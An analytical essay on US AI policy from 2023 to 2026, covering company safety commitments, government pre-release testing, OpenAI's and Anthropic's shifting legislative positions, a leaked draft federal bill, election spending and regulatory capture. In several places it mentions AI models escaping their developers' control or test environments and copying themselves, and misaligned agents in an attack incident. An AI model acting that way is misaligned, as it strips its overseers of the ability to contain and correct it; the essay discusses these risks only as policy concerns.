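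There is little sign that the commitments stopped a law. Three months later, President Biden's executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, welcomed the commitments as a valuable first step but said they "must lead towards future binding regulations" (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). President Trump later scrapped the order's reporting requirements, and Congress passed no comprehensive law. The companies' promises may have made Congress feel less urgency, but political disagreement could explain its inaction just as well.

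SB 53 has since made the expiry clause harder to interpret. The law requires safety reports for some models, so a company could argue that regulation has replaced its promise to report. The 2023 document does not specify whether a state law counts. If a state law does count, a company could treat that promise as expired even for models below SB 53's compute threshold, and neither the promise nor the law would then cover those models.

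### Government testing before release in 2026

In 2026 the companies agreed to let the US government examine some of their models before release, at first through individual agreements. On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the models can do.

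A month later Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement for new models, and that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

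| Arrangement | What the companies agreed to | What a government can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Eight pledges on testing, security and public reporting | Nothing under the document; possibly a deception claim |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Government evaluation before and after release | The announcement mentions no penalties |
| Executive order and framework, June to August 2026 | Access to covered models for up to 30 days | Nothing under the order; the framework is unpublished |
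| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing under the accord; possibly a deception claim |

An earlier version of the order may have been stricter, but reports conflict. The Next Web describes a draft from May that would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the draft "nearly identical" to the final version. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that the original draft allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies had pushed for less. If The Next Web's account is right, a voluntary arrangement replaced a mandatory one late in the process. Free Malaysia Today's account supports only the narrower claim that companies lobbied for a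 shorter review.

The companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. The framework appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. During the review, a company's employees would reportedly have limited access to its model, which would address some of the risk from internal deployment.

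Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, had the opposite worry, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both objections are reasonable because secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the review is too weak or too strict.

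The reviews were also less voluntary than the order suggests. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* says the process included threats of export controls and negotiations with several agencies. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a way around a model's safeguards. OpenAI then negotiated with the government before widely releasing GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive", and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

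A company in this position may be more exposed to government pressure than one that faces a published licensing rule, even though no court could fine it for refusing a review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds significant institutions, including the NSA's classified tests. This case is therefore a poor example of companies avoiding control by volunteering. But the pressure depends on which officials are in office and what they want, and the public cannot check whether they apply the same standard to every company.

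### The accord on superintelligence

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord also covers the companies' current models.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that companies should have four layers of protection. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. None of the four layers involves government testing.

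The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does mention that the measures might eventually belong in law, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads Sacks as treating the matter as settled. If enough legislators agreed with Sacks, the accord would reduce demand for a law in the way the model predicts.

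The accord came while senators were considering AI legislation that it could have prevented. Two weeks before the accord, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

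But the accord probably did not cause the larger bill to stall. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published early that morning, reported that the talks were already at a standstill. Cruz, who was negotiating the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Congress lacked consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

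The accord therefore resembles the government programmes Lyon describes, which appear when stronger measures are already politically infeasible. It may still make a later bill harder to pass, since opponents can now cite the audits the companies have promised. Whether this would harm the public depends on the bill. The Senate draft would have created new federal duties, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, which would have reduced its net value to the public.

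The promise of an external audit is the easiest part of the accord to check. Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028, so if the signatories hire auditors and publish the results before then, the accord will have led to something no American law yet requires. A company that never hires an auditor will have broken a public promise, though it could point to the word "should" to argue that the promise was never firm.

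### Child safety at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced age prediction for ChatGPT in September 2025, while state and federal officials were scrutinizing chatbots and children. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued the company in late August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him.

| Date in 2025 | OpenAI | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Promises parental controls within a month | |
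| 5 September | | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI's board |
| 11 September | | The FTC orders OpenAI and six other companies to provide information on chatbots and children |
| 16 September | Announces age prediction and stricter rules for teenagers | A Senate subcommittee hears from bereaved parents |
| 29 September | Releases parental controls | |

The attorneys general had more power over OpenAI than most officials did, because they were reviewing its plan to become a for-profit company. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and wrote that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). In October they let a revised restructuring proceed under agreements that included safety commitments. The FTC's orders compelled the companies to answer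 but did not accuse them of breaking the law.

Parents can use the controls to link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI may also alert them if it detects signs of serious distress in the teenager. The age prediction system estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, and applies the teenage rules when the estimate is uncertain. Under those rules, ChatGPT should not flirt with the user or discuss suicide, even for creative writing.

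Critics objected to the timing of OpenAI's age prediction announcement, which came only hours before the Senate hearing. Josh Golin, who leads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said that making a big announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing was a common tactic, which Meta had also used. He argued that OpenAI should not offer ChatGPT to minors until it could prove the product was safe for them. The Raine family's lawyer had dismissed the earlier announcement as vague promises.

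OpenAI says the work was already under way. On 2 September, before the attorneys general's letter, the FTC's orders and the hearing, it announced a plan for the following 120 days. Altman presented the rules for teenagers as a choice between conflicting principles, and said that for minors the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

The dates fit both accounts. OpenAI promised parental controls three days before it received the letter, so it could not have built them in response, but it could easily have chosen to announce age prediction on the morning of the hearing. The lawsuit explains the hurry at least as well as any bill does. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to identify minors, because it wanted to relax its restrictions for adults. In October 2025, Altman said the company planned to allow erotica for verified adults.

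OpenAI released the parental controls on schedule, but they protect only teenagers whose parents set them up, and a *Washington Post* columnist got around them within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Age prediction could cover some of the families that parental controls miss, but OpenAI began introducing it widely only in January 2026, four months after the announcement.

Demand for laws continued after the announcements. In October 2025, California enacted SB 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users and lets injured people sue. On the same day, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying that its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using such products. Two weeks later, US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

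### The California ballot measure

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had proposed a California ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI had filed a rival one. In January 2026 they combined the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children.

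A law passed by voters would prevent OpenAI from dropping its safeguards. It would also bind competitors, which OpenAI could reasonably want after paying for safeguards that some of them lacked. By working with OpenAI, Common Sense Media avoided an expensive contest between two ballot measures.

However, such a law can be too hard to change. In California, legislators generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it. A company that helps write a moderate measure might therefore prevent a stricter one for years, even if new evidence of harm appears. In the earlier example, voters might secure a law worth 45 but make one worth 80 much harder to obtain.

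The sponsors appear to have set the ballot campaign aside later in 2026 and turned to the legislature, where critics have more chances to strengthen the text and companies have more chances to weaken it.

OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent state attorneys general from suing it in October 2026, about a year after the parental controls appeared. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. This rule gave OpenAI less reason to worry that adding safeguards would amount to admitting its product had been unsafe, and so less reason to delay them. The safeguards did not, however, make it immune from liability for harm that had already happened.

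## Changes in the companies' positions on legislation

Companies may reduce the demand for a law by adopting voluntary measures, and they also tell legislators directly which laws they want. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed what they ask for, towards stricter rules in some cases and looser ones in others.

### OpenAI from licensing to preemption

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the development of models above a certain level of capability, and withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. This was among the strictest arrangements that any AI company has proposed. He also suggested independent audits, and tests of whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping.

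OpenAI asked for less regulation in Europe, where legislators were already writing a law. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default under the AI Act. This is compatible with Altman's support for licensing, since he wanted licences only for much stronger systems. But nobody had drafted a licensing law, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting one.

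In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that did not require a licence and that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should deal with the risks of AI instead. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions.

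In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for federal preemption of the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. It argued that these bills could weaken the United States in competition with China. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous. This nearly reverses his 2023 position, although an agency could in principle license developers without approving each model.

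In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote an open letter to Newsom. Lehane argued that the state should not pass any AI law that would drive startups away, according to the Korean article *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (Kim, 2026). He also asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

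OpenAI had already done both, so it would have complied from the first day. Complying this way would not necessarily have lowered its safety standards, since the EU code is stricter than SB 53 on some points, such as outside evaluation. But it would have greatly reduced OpenAI's risk of enforcement in California. If the company had broken the European code, the state's Attorney General could not have sued it for breaking its own framework, and the federal agreement carried no penalties.

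The final text of SB 53 includes a small part of this idea. It lets California accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. The Next Web reports that OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

### OpenAI's proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI then backed the New York and Illinois laws, although both have stronger requirements than California's. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal legislation that included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint lists obligations that must be carried out in sequence and depend on prerequisites it does not state. For instance, companies cannot publish comparable reports until someone has decided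 which tests they should all run.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The request came a month after the Hugging Face incident, which SB 53 did not cover.

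OpenAI defined the incidents to monitor as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" makes this definition broader than most of SB 53's existing ones, because it covers conduct that hasn't yet harmed anyone. But the definition is narrower in covering only third parties, so the new duty might not apply if a model escaped its test environment and copied itself to another of OpenAI's own servers. A safety regulator would probably want to know about such an escape at least as much as about a small data theft.

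California's legislative session ended ten days later, and no such amendment appears to have passed. OpenAI did not say whether it would support a stricter version or what it would do if the proposal failed. Governor Newsom's November recommendations address some of the same issues and go further.

OpenAI calls its new approach "reverse federalism". States would adopt compatible rules while Congress remains deadlocked, and these rules would eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before its release. But he thought the term described ordinary federalism, and he found OpenAI's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny" given how it had behaved while the bill was pending. In 2025, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin for his communications about SB 53. OpenAI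 said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics.

Others were more cynical. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

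OpenAI has made a similar change in its approach to child safety. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company negotiated over a Californian chatbot law, named after Adam Raine, that could set a national standard.

OpenAI has wanted a single set of rules since at least 2024. In 2025 it tried to get the federal government to override state laws, and in 2026 it encouraged states to copy one another's laws. But the rules it is willing to accept have become much stricter. Lehane now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

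### Anthropic's conditional support for state laws

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as first written. In July 2024 it proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", as quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how they should prevent them.

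Deterrence lets legislators avoid choosing safety techniques that may soon be outdated. But the threat of liability will not make a company careful enough if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

California legislators accepted several of Anthropic's suggested changes to SB 1047, an AI safety bill. In August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill the same week.

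In June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress was considering. He wanted federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. But also in June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised a state bill, New York's RAISE Act, for unclear definitions and suggested that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to smaller companies.

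Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. It emphasised that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and that the bill exempted startups. Anthropic preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress. It also warned that the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, and the threshold later missed most of Anthropic's own.

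Nine months later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that existing transparency laws were not enough and that governments should be able to block or withdraw models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced a detailed plan, the Advanced AI Framework. Companies that broke its rules would pay penalties tied to their global revenue, with higher penalties for repeated violations. Quartz (2026) reports that under the plan, state rules would remain in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

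The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* connects the timing of Anthropic's call to the company's interests. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Congress was negotiating over preemption, and Anthropic wanted to influence the terms.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went beyond rules for individual models and called for slower AI progress overall. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him a more capable group of misaligned agents could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement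 that included authoritarian states. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense as recently as 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the two representatives had released a discussion draft in June, which one safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Newsweek says the June draft was never formally introduced, so its text may differ from that of the FRONTIER Act.

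| Question | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models? | Independent evaluators | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Evaluators who must meet standards or licensing requirements |
| Who can block a model? | A government agency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Easier to block than under the draft, according to Hashim |
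| What happens to state laws on frontier AI? | They stay unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden |

The comparison with the FRONTIER Act comes from *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Most of the draft's details come from *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

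Under the draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This could happen even if every evaluator reported its findings honestly, because a developer in a hurry will hire a firm that tests for two days over one that tests for two months. Licensing would let the government set a minimum standard for testing.

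If an evaluator found, for example, that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the risk was imminent, the evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then petition a federal court to block the model, but it would have to make its own detailed case rather than rely only on the evaluator's report. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. No other agency or official could suspend the model.

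The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would still hear a lot about that harm, because the department would have to prove the danger to win. But requiring the judge to consider the first harm and not the second could matter in a close case.

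To obtain an order, the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 uses the same figures, but to decide which risks a company must plan for rather than when the government can act in an emergency.

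The requirement of imminence may be harder to meet than the required number of deaths. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people within the next two years. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, which is 20 times the threshold. A judge could still reasonably find that the danger was not imminent, because there was a 99 per cent chance that the attack would not happen.

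If the draft followed the June framework, it covered more than existing state laws do. In that framework, Anthropic proposed covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 53's heaviest duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to a company that spends $3 billion on research but has not yet sold anything, however much compute it uses. The framework would cover that company, along with many efficient models that SB 53 leaves out.

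The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would have left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. A month after the leak, California sued over the Hugging Face attack and asked for an injunction under general laws. Anthropic's clause might have limited what such an injunction could require.

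Hashim also criticised the draft as rigid because it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have tightened the rules after states had lost much of their power to do so. But he acknowledged that the draft's provisions on company security, escapes from containment and the automation of AI research improved on those in the FRONTIER Act.

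### What Anthropic agreed to rewrite

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the criticism a few days later. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino said Anthropic had translated its June framework into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see it in that form. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new.

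Cimino's most definite promise was that Anthropic would revise the draft's preemption section to make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. States could then provide some of the quality control that the draft lacked, but companies would again face different rules in different states. He also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that does not limit regulation at the state or federal level.

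Cimino promised only to continue the discussion about blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. Anthropic had recent experience of such a halt, because an export control order in 2026 led it to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Cimino added that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the clause that barred other agencies from suspending a model, unless the clause covered only suspensions on certain grounds.

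Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but thought the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. Cimino had compared Anthropic's procedure to the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replied that under that law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been notified, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. His proposal would protect the public better against a sudden danger. It would also let an administration that disliked a company hurt it for days or weeks before a judge looked at the evidence, so a good version would need a very fast hearing.

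Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from California, but he did not commit the company to lowering them.

On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and his team had gone beyond its intended task. He acknowledged mistakes in the process and described the document as less than a formal bill, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account makes the draft weaker evidence of what he personally wants, but the congressional offices that received it had good reason to treat it as Anthropic's position.

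No revised text appears to have become public by then. On 30 November, in the essay announcing Anthropic's pause, Amodei had instead outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. The last three go well beyond the leaked draft. Lifland considers the outline a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Until Anthropic puts the principles into legislative language, nobody can compare them with the FRONTIER Act clause by clause.

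### Google and Meta

Google's position has changed less. In 2023 it opposed a single AI regulator of the kind Altman wanted and preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI.

Meta opposed SB 1047 too, arguing that it would discourage developers from releasing models that anyone can download. In September 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was among the technology leaders who raised their hands at a closed Senate meeting when asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, though this did not commit him to any particular law. Like OpenAI, Meta was more positive about SB 53 after Newsom had signed it. It called the law a positive step while preparing to fund state candidates who favoured lighter rules.

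### Money spent on elections

Much of the industry's election money goes to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections but may not give money to candidates. The largest gifts and plans connected to the frontier developers are these:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future, which supports one federal standard and opposes separate state rules | About $25 million | 2025 |
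| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards | $20 million | February 2026 |
| Meta | Its own super PACs for state elections | About $65 million planned | Reported February 2026 |

Brockman's donations were personal, so they do not establish OpenAI's position, but they make the company's message harder to interpret. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 while Brockman, its president, was one of the main funders of Leading the Future, which wanted to stop states from making their own AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI companies, was another large donor. The group chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

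Anthropic's gift to Public First Action conflicts somewhat with the company's draft bill. The group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress adopts stronger safeguards, and critics of the draft thought its safeguards were too weak to justify doing so.

AI companies had spent at least $55.7 million on the midterm elections by 29 September 2026, according to a New York Times count cited in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026). This is less than the total gifts in the table, perhaps because the groups had not spent everything they received or the count left out some donors and state races.

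### Two opposite accusations of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is meant to govern. Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite versions of it. Safety advocates say the companies want weak federal rules that displace stronger state ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, says Anthropic in particular wants heavy rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he said was harming startups.

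Sacks's argument depends on some compliance costs being fixed. Suppose that audits, reports and legal advice cost every covered company $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might support such a law despite the cost, because it would hurt its smaller competitors more.

Altman's 2023 proposal fits this theory best, since a licence can keep a competitor out altogether. Amodei's plan for pacing also gives it some support, because companies already in front are more likely to stay there if every company must slow down. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult. Another example is Anthropic's complaint to the US government that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had extracted information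 from Anthropic's models. Some AI researchers dismissed the complaint as an attempt to get Chinese open-weight models banned, which would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

The laws that Anthropic has supported fit the theory much less well. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic has no interest in harming startups because they are among its most important customers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* likewise describes the June framework as aimed at the top of the industry. A startup with $100 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million would be exempt. The burden would fall hardest on well-funded companies just above the thresholds, not on the small developers that Sacks says he wants to protect.

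Safety advocates can point to proposals that would reduce regulation of the companies themselves. Anthropic's draft included self-certified evaluators, a demanding court test, a ban on new federal standards and an override of state laws. OpenAI asked in 2025 for European or federal commitments to count in California. Hashim thinks the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its concerns about safety. Mowshowitz, whom he quotes, wrote that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

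The leaked text supports this criticism more strongly, because each of those provisions would make it harder to stop or penalise Anthropic itself. However, the draft would also have created duties and powers that no state law contains, including a procedure for blocking a model. A company that wanted only weak rules could have stayed silent and let Congress remain deadlocked, or backed the ten-year freeze, which Anthropic publicly opposed.

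A company could also favor rules that are expensive to follow but rarely lead to penalties, because they would burden smaller competitors without seriously threatening the largest developers. Requiring an annual audit by an evaluator the company chooses comes close to this, which is a reason to license the evaluators and keep the exemption for small companies.

### The case for a single national standard

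The companies' strongest argument for federal rules is that developers do not train a separate model for each state, a point made in an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. One training run can cost billions of dollars and use data and computers from all over the country. A Californian law that changes how a company trains its models also changes the product for people in Texas, who had no vote on that law. The article argues that this conflicts with the principle that a state should not project its laws into other states. The Supreme Court tolerated a similar effect when it upheld California's rules on how pigs must be kept if their meat is sold in the state, even when the farms are elsewhere, but the article distinguishes that case from AI.

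Different reporting rules in each state could also make the reported information harder to use. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a policy analyst quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, supported a national transparency rule but argued that 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in 2025 that many state bills went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and criminal penalties.

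These are good arguments against 50 unrelated laws, but the three existing state laws on frontier safety share a template, although New York and Illinois add stronger requirements. Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest one. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in New York and Illinois, and also California's 15-day deadline, which doesn't apply to emergencies. The problem would become serious if states imposed conflicting duties, for example if one required a company to keep records of users' conversations for safety investigations and another required it to delete them for privacy.

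Cimino also argued that preemption is a normal part of American law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In both fields, though, a federal agency reviews safety before anyone may operate a reactor or sell such a device. Anthropic's draft would have overridden the state laws without giving any agency comparable power.

For now, Congress may not pass either a strong or a weak standard. The Institute for Law & AI calculated before the 2026 midterm elections that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a new moratorium on state laws through the ordinary process, and it thought that most likely nothing would pass. In that case the states would continue to write the rules, and OpenAI's plan to build a national standard from matching state laws would be more realistic than the federal preemption it asked for in 2025.

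## Evidence on whether the shifts were meant to avoid regulation

Several outside groups score AI companies on their safety practices or record how the companies' policies change. Their work is good evidence that companies have weakened some commitments. None of these groups set out to learn why, so judging the companies' motives requires other evidence.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

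The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as safety benchmarks and whistleblower protections. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

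No company scored higher than a C+. The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The changes were quite different. Anthropic deleted its pause commitment, while OpenAI kept a duty to halt development at its Critical level but added a competitor clause.

The overall scores of these four companies nevertheless rose slightly compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

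| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 | Weakened a pause pledge, according to the 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B– | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C– | Yes |
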